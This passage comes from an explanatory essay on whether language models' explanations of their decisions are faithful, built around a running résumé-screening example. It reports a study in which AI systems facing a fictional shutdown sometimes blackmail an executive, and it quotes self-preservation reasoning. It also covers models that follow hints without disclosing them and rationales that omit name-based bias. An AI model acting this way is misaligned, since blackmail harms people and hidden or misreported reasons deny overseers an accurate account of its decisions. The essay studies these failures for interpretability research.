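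Noise also inflates the correlation. The causal score counts random changes in a model's answers as effects of the deletions, and these changes occur only on questions where the answers vary. Some negative relation between answer consistency and the causal score would therefore appear even if the deletions had no effect.

In the paper's worked example, a newborn has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, and GPT-4o-mini answers that tests will probably show a low level of parathyroid hormone. It cites five concepts, including DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism. The researchers count both as causal because the answer changed when they deleted them. But the printed case mentions neither, because they are the model's own conclusions. If deleting them removed nothing, the model received the same question twice, and only chance could have changed its answer. Without these two concepts,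 the model's score in the example falls from three out of five to one out of five.

When the researchers only rephrased the same question, one of the three versions also got a different answer. An answer that changes with the wording will sometimes also change when they delete a concept, regardless of what that concept contributed.

The removal test can also miss concepts that matter, because when two clues support the same answer, the model may still give that answer after either one is removed. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge this and note that deleting a term can make the question less coherent.

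Some of the published figures don't match. According to the abstract, 23.3% of cited concepts changed the answer when deleted, but the six models' scores average 25%, as do the scores for right and wrong answers when weighted by the number of each. One table gives DeepSeek-R1's text similarity as 0.66 and another as 0.59. MiniMax has the most consistent answers in one table, at 0.93, but another table gives MiniMax 0.91 and MedGemma 0.96. None of these differences would reverse the finding that most deletions left the answer unchanged.

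The design would be much stronger if the researchers also asked the unchanged question as often as the altered ones, to find out how many answer changes occur by chance. They could also delete concepts that the model did not cite. If those deletions changed the answer as often as deleting cited concepts did, the citations would carry no information about what the model used.

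## Whether models know their own reasons better than outsiders do

In the experiments with hints and altered résumés, models left influential factors out of their rationales. A recruiter could accept those results and still trust the screening model's explanation more than anyone else's, because the model made the decision and may have information about it that an outsider lacks. Similarly, few people would expect a stranger to know better than they do why they took a job.

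### What people know about their own choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often know no more about their reasons than a stranger would. In one of their studies, passersby judged the quality of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

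A more informative experiment, by Nisbett and Bellows, resembles the hiring case. Women read a long file about a woman applying to be a counselor at a crisis center. The researchers independently varied whether the file described her as attractive, gave her superb academic credentials, mentioned a serious car accident, or described her spilling coffee over the interviewer's desk, and whether participants expected to meet her. Participants rated how likable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, then reported how much each factor had affected each rating. The researchers could work out the real effects by comparing the average ratings of participants in different conditions.

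A second group, the observers, never saw a file. They answered questions such as how much they would like someone if they knew she was attractive. The table gives correlations, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

| Rating | Participants' reports and observers' guesses | Participants' reports and real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Likable | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathetic | 0.84 | 0.14 |
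| Intelligent | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Flexible | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants reported accurately what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but the observers guessed just as accurately (0.98). For the other three ratings, the participants' reports had almost no relation to the real effects, and the observers made much the same mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were applying shared theories about what usually causes what. Everyone knows that good grades make a person seem intelligent, but hardly anyone thinks that expecting to meet people makes them seem nicer, an effect earlier research had found.

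The participants and observers agreed because they had learned the same theories, whether or not those theories were right. Similarly, models learn conventional reasons from human text and repeat them. Nisbett and Wilson also proposed that an accurate report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than the guesses of observers who have a general description of the situation. This standard applies well to models.

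The experiment is weaker than it looks in the table. Each correlation compares averages for only five factors, so a measured correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.9. The real effects are also group averages, so a participant who knew that the spilled coffee had put her off would count as mistaken if most of the others didn't mind it. Other psychologists objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report on. One reanalysis of the job-applicant experiment, using different statistical tests, found clear evidence that participants had access to their own mental processes.

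Nisbett and Wilson themselves noted that the shoppers may have denied the influence of position to avoid looking foolish. They also noted that, in some of the studies, the factor the researchers varied may have mattered less than the one people named.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophy article about the stockings, makes a different objection, that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. On that view, a shopper could know that she compared the knit of each pair without knowing that the pairs' positions had influenced the comparison. This may be a sound defence of introspection, but it doesn't help the recruiter, who wants to know what caused the rejection.

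### Predicting a model from its explanations

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, by Mayne, Kang and colleagues, makes the strongest argument so far for trusting self-explanations. It compares models with outsiders, testing 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of cases. Six of the seven sets of cases came from ordinary records, with questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave. Each pair in these six sets was two real records that differed in at most two details. The seventh set consisted of moral dilemmas.

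The tested model gives a verdict and an explanation for the first case. A second model, the predictor, sees both cases and the first verdict, and predicts what the tested model will answer on the second case. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers then run the tested model on the second case to check the predictions, and average the results over five predictors.

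Their measure, normalized simulatability gain, is the share of the predictors' errors that the explanations remove:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.50% of the time without explanations and 82.05% of the time with them:

(0.8205 − 0.7250) / (1 − 0.7250) = 0.0955 / 0.2750 ≈ 0.347

GPT-5.2's explanations removed about 35% of the errors. Across all 18 models, the reduction ranged from 11% for the smallest Qwen model to 37% for Gemma 3 4B. It was greater for larger models within the Qwen family, but size made no clear difference among the commercial models. These results are evidence against the idea that self-explanations are pure invention.

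How much an explanation helps also depends on the predictor. The three open-weight predictors gained 11 or 12 points of accuracy from the explanations. The two stronger ones, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, gained only about 5 because they were already right nearly 80% of the time without them. An even better predictor might gain less.

Part of the gain came from fewer false predictions that the tested model would change its verdict. When the verdict stayed the same, the predictors wrongly expected a change in 17% to 39% of cases without the explanation, depending on the predictor, and in 12% to 20% with it. An explanation that concentrates on a patient's chest pain suggests that a small change in cholesterol won't matter. But an explanation from a different model could give the same hint.

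### What an outsider's explanation is worth

Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer, and measured the gain again. They used the top three models from each family.

| Family | Gain from the model's own explanations | Gain from other models' explanations | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
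| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |

Self-explanations did better than other models' explanations in every family. The differences are too reliable to be due to chance, but they are small. The other models' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the gain. The points are shares of the predictors' errors, so for predictors that start at 72% accuracy, even the largest difference, 4.3 points, is only about 1.2 more correct predictions per hundred.

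If the hiring case behaves like these, the recruiter could ignore the screening model's rationale, read a rival model's rationale for the same rejection, and predict the screening model's next decisions almost as well. An outsider can supply most of what makes the rationale useful, much as the observers in the job-applicant experiment could match the participants. Unlike those observers, the outside models fall slightly short, so the model's own explanation does contain something extra.

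The source of the extra information is less clear. A reasoning model might draw on the chain of thought it wrote before its answer, which the outside model never saw. That can't fully explain the advantage, because the Gemma 3 models write no such reasoning and still had one. Mayne and colleagues suggest that models may be able to examine their own decision-making, or may have learned some facts about themselves during training.

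The comparison also favors self-explanations. The outside model was explaining its own verdict, which happened to be the same, and it had no record of the tested model's other decisions. An auditor with several hundred past verdicts from the screening model could probably write a better explanation, perhaps one as good as the model's own. The experiment shows that a model's explanation contains information that its verdict on the case does not, but an outsider might get that information by observing more of the model's decisions.

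### A principle that applied to only one case

One of the moral dilemmas shows how a sensible explanation can fail. A vehicle will kill four men if it continues straight ahead and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures".

The researchers then swapped the genders, so that continuing would kill four women and swerving would kill four men. The principle gives the same answer as before, but this time GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Its explanations never mentioned gender, the only thing that had changed. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same on this question.

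If someone had run the first dilemma a hundred times to check the first explanation, GPT-5.2 might have given the same principle every time. None of the answers would have looked wrong, because staying on course does follow from that principle. Only a test of consistency across cases, such as the second dilemma, could expose the problem.

Each model answered each case only once, so a single reversal could be random, but that is less likely when two models from different companies reverse in the same way.

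"Limited leadership experience" is harder to test than the principle in the dilemma because it doesn't specify how much experience would be enough. The recruiter can get a more precise claim by asking the model what change to the application would have led to an interview, then test that claim by making the change and running the model again. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models this way on classifying the sentiment of a text and judging how two sentences are logically related. They asked each model for the smallest edit to a text that would change its own answer. Larger models were substantially more likely to propose an edit that did change it. The researchers conclude that users should check such explanations instead of assuming they are reliable.

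### How often explanations mislead, and how much is chance

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the second verdict wrong after reading it. About 15% of explanations from the smallest Qwen model were highly misleading, compared with 6% to 9% for the commercial models. When the task was to predict a person's income, explanations misled more often if the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in race, sex or age. The models mostly seemed to have trouble describing how they used the facts that mattered most to the task, rather than hiding the influence of race or sex.

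The average gain also varied widely by subject. It was 43% for the diabetes cases but only 6% for the moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse. Gemma 3 12B had a gain of −30% on the dilemmas, meaning the predictors made 30% more errors after reading its explanations.

Some of these failures would occur even with completely faithful explanations, because nobody can perfectly predict a model whose answers vary from run to run. To measure this, the researchers had two models answer the second cases many times, then calculated the score of an ideal predictor that always chooses the tested model's most common answer.

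For Qwen3-32B, this ideal predictor would reach a gain of 77.8%, while the real predictors reached 35.6%. Their accuracy was 71.2% without explanations and 81.4% with them, and the ideal predictor's would be 93.6%. With explanations, the real predictors fell 18.6 points short of perfect accuracy, and randomness accounts for 6.4 of those points, or about a third. For Gemma 3 27B, the ideal predictor's gain would be 91.0% and the measured gain was 34.9%, so randomness accounts for only about a seventh of the shortfall.

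Not all of the rest is unfaithfulness in the strict sense, because a predictor may draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate explanation, and a short explanation can't cover every detail that might differ in the next case. Even so, these models were far more predictable than their explanations made them, so the explanations could be much better.

### Training a known rule into a model

All these studies have to infer a model's real reasons from its behavior. Another approach is to train chosen reasons into a model and then ask the model what they are. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in *Self-Interpretability* (2025).

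The researchers invented 100 decision-makers, each with a different kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a condo. The options differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. They then trained the models on 50 choices by each character, without including the weights in the training data.

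Random weights address the problem that Nisbett and Wilson identified. A model can't guess from common sense that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings, because the researchers might equally well have made him love them. To check this, the researchers also put the questions to the models before this training. The answers were almost uncorrelated with the weights that the trained models used (0.10 for GPT-4o and −0.01 for GPT-4o-mini).

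The trained models learned to choose as the characters would. In separate conversations, without access to those choices, they reported how heavily they weighed each attribute. The correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. These reports are clearly better than an outsider's guess, but a correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70% of the variation in the weights unexplained.

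The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters, and the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The models also became more accurate about preferences that nobody had trained into them. For comparison, the best result Plunkett and colleagues found for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

An accurate report doesn't show that the model examined its own decision-making. Plunkett and colleagues allow that the training on choices may, as a side effect, have taught the models to report the matching weights. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) raise a similar objection to other evidence for introspection. In one earlier experiment, researchers sorted a model's internal states into two groups and had the model learn from examples which group each new text belonged to. The model did well, which seemed to show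 that it had access to its own states. Singh and colleagues showed that simple classifiers given only the input text did as well or better, so the model didn't meet Nisbett and Wilson's standard of outperforming an outside observer.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) makes a fairer comparison by training a copy of Llama 3.1 8B and several other models on the same task, describing which inputs activate particular features inside Llama 3.1 8B. The copy scored 76 out of 100, Qwen3 8B scored 70, and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored between 64 and 74, depending on the setup. A model therefore seems to have an advantage in explaining itself. But the older Llama 3 8B scored 77, so close relatives of a model may explain it as well as it explains itself. The outside explanations in Mayne and colleagues' experiment all came from other model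 families, so some of the gap of 1.7 to 4.3 points may reflect similarity within a family.

The most relevant result for the recruiter is that a model can follow a rule well before it can report it. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with the Qwen3 models and saved versions of the largest, with 32 billion parameters, at several points during training. In an early version, the weights the model used had a correlation of 0.82 with the weights it was meant to learn, but only 0.25 with the weights it reported. In a later version, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the training included no reports.

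The reported weights were averages over 24 answers per character, and averaging removes most random error. The errors in the early version's reports were therefore mostly consistent, and asking it more often would not have revealed the rule. Smaller models also learned to make the right choices, but their reports stayed poor. In the versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reported weights tended to run opposite to the weights the models used, which the researchers can't explain.

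Atkinson and colleagues also looked for the difference inside the models. They trained 32 pairs of small add-ons for the 32-billion-parameter model. Both add-ons in a pair learned the same character's preferences, but one was attached to the early version of the model and the other to the later version. The researchers then measured how much each part of an add-on contributed to making decisions and to reporting the weights. In models that reported accurately, both tasks relied most on layer 38 of 64. In models that reported inaccurately, reporting also relied most on layer 38, but deciding relied most on layer 49. The researchers suspect that the model can report a preference only if it stores the preference early enough in the network for its existing reporting mechanisms to use it.

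This fits the account of verdict and rationale as two computations that may or may not share information. It also offers a way to check a model's reports without knowing the truth. The overlap between the parts used for the two tasks averaged 0.34 in accurate reporters and 0.08 in inaccurate ones, where 1 means that both tasks used the same parts in the same proportions. But the two groups' scores partly overlapped, so the measure can separate groups of models but can't show whether a particular model is reliable. A low score is only weak evidence that a model's reports are wrong, since the model may report its rule correctly in some other way.

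## Whether a faithful rationale has to be consistent

Many researchers who reject the recruiter's argument accept the weaker claim that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. If they are right, ten conflicting rationales are enough to discredit the model's explanations, even though ten matching ones prove little. The mirror argument, in which the recruiter concludes that reasons are invented because they vary, would then be largely correct.

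### The prediction assumption

Jacovi and Goldberg's paper is an influential source of the weaker claim. They collected the assumptions behind published tests of faithfulness, including one they call the prediction assumption: a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs "if and only if its reasoning is similar".

One argument for requiring consistency starts from the assumption that similar verdicts on similar cases come from similar reasoning. A faithful explanation reflects that reasoning, so the explanations should be similar too. On this view, a method that explains such cases differently is unfaithful.

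Jacovi and Goldberg remark that the assumption is more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it, because a disproof needs only a few suitable cases, while a proof would require checking a very large number of inputs, or even all possible ones. They spelled out the assumption because other researchers were relying on it, and left the debate about its validity to later work.

The phrase "if and only if" claims both that similar reasoning leads to similar decisions and that similar decisions come from similar reasoning. The rule about explanations depends on the second claim, which is doubtful. Two recruiters can reject the same candidate, one over the leadership record and the other over the employment gap, and separate models may do the same. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the term "decision-basis multiplicity" for equally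 good models that reach the same decision about the same input on different evidence. It cautions, though, that different explanations do not conclusively prove different mechanisms.

Even where the assumption holds, the rule counts against the method as a whole, not against every explanation. If the same reasoning lies behind all ten rejections, but five rationales cite the leadership record and five cite the gap, one group of five may still be right.

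Herrewijnen and colleagues object that people can't easily tell which inputs count as similar for a language model, since removing a comma may change its output. The recruiter avoids this problem by submitting exactly the same application each time, but still doesn't know whether the model always reasons about it the same way.

Explanations can also vary when the decision stays the same. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) studies a method that splits a prediction into contributions from each input feature. Repeating the same workflow with different random seeds can produce different explanations for the same query, and some of this variation comes from the explanation method alone. Differing rationales could therefore reflect different decisions or noisy descriptions of a single decision.

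### Tests that compare outputs with outputs

In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank call self-consistency "a necessary, but not sufficient test for faithfulness". They mainly criticize the faithfulness tests that other researchers use, most of which change the input or the chain of thought and compare the model's outputs before and after. These tests don't examine the model's internals, so passing them shows only that the outputs are consistent with each other. The model could still compute its answer and its explanation in unrelated ways.

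To show how much the tests differ, Parcalabescu and Frank ran them on the same 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. The table gives the share of examples that each of two models passed on one of these tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another.

| What the researchers did | What counts as a pass | LLaMA 2 7B | GPT2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words into the input | The explanation mentions the words if they changed the answer | 65% | 58% |
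| Suggested an answer in the prompt | The reasoning mentions the suggestion if it changed the answer | 1% | 100% |
| Cut the chain of thought short | The answer changes | 53% | 0% |
| Replaced the chain of thought with dots | The answer changes | 57% | 0% |
| Added a mistake to the chain of thought | The answer changes | 58% | 0% |
| Reworded the start of the chain of thought | The answer stays the same | 47% | 100% |

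GPT2, a weak model that hardly did better than guessing on this task, kept its answer whatever the researchers did to its reasoning. Some tests count an unchanged answer as a pass and others count it as a failure, so the same behavior resulted in scores of both 100% and 0%. This disagreement shows that the tests don't all measure the same thing, but some of them may still measure an aspect of faithfulness.

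Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, defend tests that change the input. If a change shifts the probabilities of a model's answers, the model's reasoning depends on the part that changed, and researchers can check whether the explanation reflects this. Siegel and colleagues add that looking inside a model is not guaranteed to work either. Later work found that one method for identifying what models know from their internal states often picked up unrelated features.

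This seems right about influence. If swapping a name changes the rejection rate, the researchers have learned that the decision depends on the name, not just whether two texts agree. But the test can be too easy to pass. Siegel and colleagues point out that an explanation that copied the entire input would never omit an influential word.

The paper gives less support for the claim that faithfulness requires consistency than for the claim that consistency is not enough. Parcalabescu and Frank tie faithfulness to a model's inner workings and allow that a model could use the same internal parameters while giving contradictory answers. If so, a contradiction between outputs doesn't show that the answer and the explanation came from different processes.

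They also repeated the tests three times with seven models. The published tests' results varied considerably because the models wrote different explanations in each run. Their own measure, which compares how much each part of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation, varied little. They report that these contributions stayed almost equal even when the explanations differed. The scores are averages over 100 examples, which may hide larger changes in single cases, but the result suggests that a model can change the wording of its explanation without changing the grounds for its answer.

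Newer studies also find that faithfulness tests disagree. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two faithfulness measures gave opposite results for about 48% of explanations on a set of commonsense questions, averaged over four models. That is close to the 50% disagreement expected from two coin tosses.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained three small models to do better on one faithfulness test and checked whether they also improved on others. Among four tests that corrupt the chain of thought, training for one raised the score on another in 96 of 144 comparisons. If training had no effect on the other tests, scores would rise by chance in about half of the comparisons. The tests therefore overlap, but not enough for one to replace another.

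### Scoring whether a rationale favors its own verdict

*A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* (Zhao and Daumé, 2025) starts from the narrower requirement that a faithful explanation of a verdict can't also support the opposite verdict. In the paper's example, GPT-4 explains why a hotel review is genuine and then why it is fake, and both explanations cite the review's positive language.

Their score uses the weight of evidence, a statistical measure of how far a piece of evidence favors a hypothesis over its negation. It compares the odds of the verdict with and without the rationale:

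score = ln [P(verdict | case, rationale) / P(opposite | case, rationale)] − ln [P(verdict | case) / P(opposite | case)]

By Bayes' rule, this score equals the logarithm of how many times more likely the rationale is given the verdict than given its opposite. Suppose the screening model gives "reject" a probability of 0.9 on the application alone, or odds of 9 to 1. If adding "limited leadership experience" raises the probability to 0.96, the score is ln 24 − ln 9, or about 1. If adding "nine years in logistics" instead lowers it from 0.9 to 0.8, the score is ln 4 − ln 9, or about −0.8. Zhao and Daumé count scores below 0 as inconsistent and scores above 2 as consistent.

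Zhao and Daumé trained three open models to detect fake hotel and product reviews and had them explain their verdicts. Consistency scores were negative for 61.7% of Yi-1.5's explanations, 75.4% of Llama-2's and 85.6% of Mistral's. Zhao and Daumé infer that the explanations with negative scores are also unfaithful.

A negative score may mean less than that, because it shows that the model became less sure of its verdict, not that the explanation favors the opposite one. If a model gives a verdict a probability of 0.999 on the review alone and 0.95 with the explanation, the score is about −4, even though the model still strongly favors the verdict. Models trained on a narrow task are often very confident, and an explanation adds text that the training did not include, so some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar format. Replacing the explanation with an irrelevant sentence of the same length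 would show how much.

The rankings also depend somewhat on the prompt. When Zhao and Daumé computed the scores with three differently worded prompts, the rank correlations between versions were roughly 0.2 to 0.6.

Next, they trained the models to give higher-scoring explanations. They sampled 80 explanations for each review, ranked them by score, and trained the models to prefer those near the top to those near the bottom. To see whether faithfulness improved too, they trained a "student" model on 10 or 20 of the original model's verdicts with their explanations, then tested how well the student predicted the original model's verdicts on new reviews. The student saw no explanations during the test. The last two columns of the table give the student's F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 100 is perfect.

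| Model and reviews | Consistency before | Consistency after | Student's F1 before | Student's F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, hotels | −5.6 | −0.5 | 66.2 | 69.8 |
| Llama-2, hotels | −3.9 | 2.7 | 58.3 | 63.4 |
| Yi-1.5, hotels | 1.3 | 5.1 | 66.0 | 70.9 |
| Mistral, products | −6.5 | −3.7 | 85.2 | 86.7 |
| Llama-2, products | −4.4 | −1.8 | 89.2 | 91.6 |
| Yi-1.5, products | −1.7 | 0.1 | 75.5 | 85.2 |

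Zhao and Daumé report a 43% to 292% improvement in consistency and a 1.5 to 9.7 point improvement in faithfulness. The percentages are misleading because consistency scores can be negative or positive. The 43% is Mistral's rise from −6.5 to −3.7, which still leaves its average explanation inconsistent. The 292% is Yi-1.5's rise from 1.3 to 5.1, a smaller gain than Llama-2's 6.6 points on the same reviews.

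The two scales also can't be converted into each other, because one measures changes in a model's log-odds and the other measures how well a second model, the student, imitates it. The largest student gain, 9.7 points, came with the smallest gain in consistency, 1.8. Across all six rows, the correlation between the gains is about −0.2. Without the last row it is about 0.8, so six rows are too few to show whether greater consistency brings greater faithfulness.

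Every student improved, which is some evidence of a link, but the students may have learned to spot fake reviews. The original models were right about 94% of the time, so a student that gets better at that task also gets better at predicting the models' answers. A rationale that points clearly to one label would teach the student the task, whether or not the original model had used the clue it mentions.

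### Contradiction and difference

Consistency could mean that a rationale doesn't support opposite verdicts, or that every run gives the same reason. The claim that a faithful rationale has to be consistent is much more plausible if it means not supporting opposite verdicts than if it means giving the same reason every time.

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define consistency as the requirement that cases with the same explanation get the same verdict. For a given case, they measure it by the probability that another case with the same explanation gets the same verdict. If a model that screens job candidates gives "led a team of four for one year" as its reason in 100 cases, rejecting 60 and advancing 40, the consistency for each rejected candidate is about 0.6.

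Their requirement doesn't apply in reverse, so inputs with the same label can have different explanations. A program that recognizes landscapes might label one photo "savannah" because it contains a zebra and another because it contains a baobab tree. These explanations don't conflict, and the difference between them doesn't lower the score. But the measure does need explanations that recur. If each one is worded differently, no two cases share an explanation and there is nothing to compare, so anyone applying the measure to free-text rationales first has to group them by the reasons they cite.

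A rationale that fits opposite verdicts doesn't explain either one, as when the model cites the same leadership record against Yusuf Demir and in favor of Thomas Clark. The reason may still be real, since the same fact can count for or against a candidate depending on the other facts. Nine years in logistics might help one candidate and make another look overqualified. But a rationale that mentions only the nine years leaves out whatever made them count for or against the candidate.

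Two rationales can name different reasons without conflicting. "Rejected for limited leadership experience" and "rejected for a two-year employment gap" both favor rejection. Even "the gap alone decided this" and "the leadership record alone decided this" can both be true if they describe different runs. Rationales conflict when they make incompatible claims about the model in general. For example, "the model ignores employment gaps" and "the model rejects people with long gaps" can't both be true of the same model.

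### Different grounds in different runs

Whether different runs can have different grounds depends on when the model reaches its verdict. If "reject" is the first thing it outputs, the model computes the probabilities for the verdict in a single pass over the application. That computation is the same in all ten runs, apart from small numerical differences, and only the random draw varies. The prediction assumption is partly justified in this case. A single computation can rest on several reasons, but if each of the ten rationales names a different sole reason, most of them are wrong or incomplete.

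A model that reasons before answering is different, because it may sample hundreds of tokens before giving its verdict. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) conclude that one chain of thought isn't enough to understand such a model, because it is only one sample from a distribution of possible chains. They therefore keep the reasoning up to and including a chosen sentence, have the model continue from there many times, and compare the verdicts with those it reaches when it writes a different sentence at that point.

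In one experiment, they had a small model, Qwen3-8B, screen résumés for a mid-level IT job, using prompts that Karvonen and Marks had assembled. The model had to say yes or no to interviewing each candidate. They picked eight prompts on which its answers varied between runs. On average, it said yes to the same prompt in 46% of runs.

For each version of each résumé, they generated 500 chains of thought and had the model continue once from every sentence. They grouped similar sentences into 32 clusters per résumé and calculated how much each cluster shifted the verdict:

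effect = P(yes | reasoning up to and including the sentence) − P(yes | reasoning up to just before it)

Sentences calling the candidate overqualified were among those that pushed the answer most strongly towards "no". Sentences about qualities unrelated to the job, such as speaking both English and Spanish, often lowered the candidate's chances too. By contrast, "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a "no" 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer.

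These results make it likely that two runs can reject the same candidate for different reasons. One chain of thought may bring up overqualification and another something else in the résumé, and each consideration makes a "no" more likely in its own run. The study supports this explanation but doesn't directly demonstrate it, because it measured average effects and did not trace individual pairs of runs.

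In the hiring case, suppose the model's reasoning takes one of three directions early on. Overall, it rejects the candidate in 70% of runs.

| What the reasoning turns to | Share of runs | Chance of rejection afterwards | Change from 70% | Rejections in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leadership record | 40% | 90% | +20 points | 36 |
| The employment gap | 40% | 80% | +10 points | 32 |
| Nine years in logistics | 20% | 10% | −60 points | 2 |

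About half of the 70 rejections follow reasoning about leadership, and nearly half follow reasoning about the gap. If each rationale reports the reasoning that led to its own rejection, the recruiter will see a mixture of the two reasons. The chance that ten rejections all follow reasoning about leadership is about 0.1%. A model that cited limited leadership experience every time would be consistent but would give the wrong reason about half the time.

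A removal test on the application could easily miss this. Suppose the recruiter deletes the gap, and the runs in which the model would have turned to it are spread over the other two directions in the same proportions as before. The rejection rate falls only from 70% to 63%, although the gap had led to 32 of every 70 rejections. The test measures how much the model's verdicts depend on the gap across all runs, while a rationale is about one run.

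### When varying reasons are still unfaithful

A model's rationales may vary because it decides on different grounds in different runs, but it can also write a reason into its chain of thought that has little effect on what follows. Macar and colleagues tested four models on a fictional scenario in which an AI system at a company learns that it will soon be shut down, and sometimes blackmails the executive responsible for the shutdown. The AI's reasoning may include sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations".

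Deleting a sentence isn't enough to test its effect, because the model may write the same idea again later. The researchers therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the reasoning. Removing the statements about self-preservation took very few attempts and hardly changed how often the models resorted to blackmail. Sentences that laid out a plan had a larger effect. The researchers don't treat this as proof that self-preservation plays no role, since it could influence a model without appearing in the text.

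They also found that inserting handwritten sentences, or sentences from other models, to discourage blackmail usually had close to zero effect. Sentences that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects. Tests that plant a mistake in a chain of thought may therefore underestimate how much a model relies on its reasoning.

A rationale can also describe its own run accurately but omit what influenced that run, as when the names Demir and Clark influenced the reasoning in the hiring case. The résumé experiment varied the names in its prompts, and the name affected which sentences the model wrote. In a statistical analysis, those sentences accounted for about 78% of the difference in decisions between Black female and white male candidates.

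Hints work in a similar way. The researchers collected 40 chains of thought in which a model had followed a hint to a wrong answer without mentioning it. They gave the same model opening portions of each chain, without the hint, and had it finish the reasoning 100 times. The model reached the hinted answer more often as the portions got longer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. They call this "nudged reasoning". On this account, the reasoning helps produce the answer but is slightly biased throughout, so a reader may find no false statement in it.

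### Consistency between a rationale and the model's behavior

Rationales for single runs may differ, but a description of the model's general behavior should change only if the behavior does. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to simulate flips of 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads. If a coin has a 0.7 probability of heads, the model's sequences of flips should vary between runs, but the correct description of the coin stays the same. For the screening model, the equivalent would be a statement such as "about half of the rejections depend on leadership".

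At first, the model could not describe coins it had seen only as flips in training. The researchers then rewarded it for stating a probability that fitted its own flips. On coins held out of this extra training, the match between stated and actual probabilities rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect. In a second experiment, they trained a model to state rules about which requests it would refuse, and another model's success in predicting its refusals from those rules rose from 36% to 92%.

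Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, generalize this into a proposal to train language models for consistency across related inputs, with faithful self-description as a special case. This requires what a model outputs about itself to agree with what it does on other cases, but doesn't require the model to repeat itself. A model could pass by giving ten different accurate accounts of ten runs, and would fail if it recited the same false rule every time.

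*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) applies this type of check to single explanations. It tests the edits that models propose, as Kalyvas and colleagues later did. In one example, Llama 2 rejects a biology graduate for a senior software job and proposes changing the degree to computer science. It accepts the edited résumé in a new conversation, so the explanation passes.

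They consider a failed check less informative than a passed one, since another prompt or another sample might have produced a faithful explanation. This seems to conflict with Jacovi and Goldberg's remark that their assumption is better at disproving faithfulness, but the two concern different claims. One unfaithful explanation shows that a model's explanations are not always faithful, but it doesn't show that the next one will be unfaithful too.

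### Arbitrary decisions and accurate reports

A model that rejects a candidate over leadership in one run and over an employment gap in the next is deciding arbitrarily. The result depends on a random draw, and someone with an identical application may get an interview. The résumé experiment used prompts chosen because their answers varied, and the outcome was close to a coin toss.

This is a serious objection to using the model, but the fault lies in the decision, not the report. Suppose a company randomly assigns each application to one of two managers with different standards. The rejection letters will give different reasons. Each letter can be honest, and the candidates would still have good grounds to complain. Sending everyone the same letter would make it harder for them to do so.

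The accurate reports leave out the random draw that determined which reason the model used. "Rejected because of the employment gap" is true of a run whose reasoning focused on the gap, but a fuller report would add that the reasoning could as easily have focused on leadership. The recruiter can find this out by running the application many times and reporting how often each reason came up.

Lowering the temperature would only favor whichever direction is most probable under the model, which may not be the one the company would choose. A company that wants equal treatment has to decide which criteria count and make the model's decisions follow them. Training the model only to give the same reason each time would leave its decisions as arbitrary as before and hide this from anyone reading the rationales.

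## One verdict with several sufficient reasons

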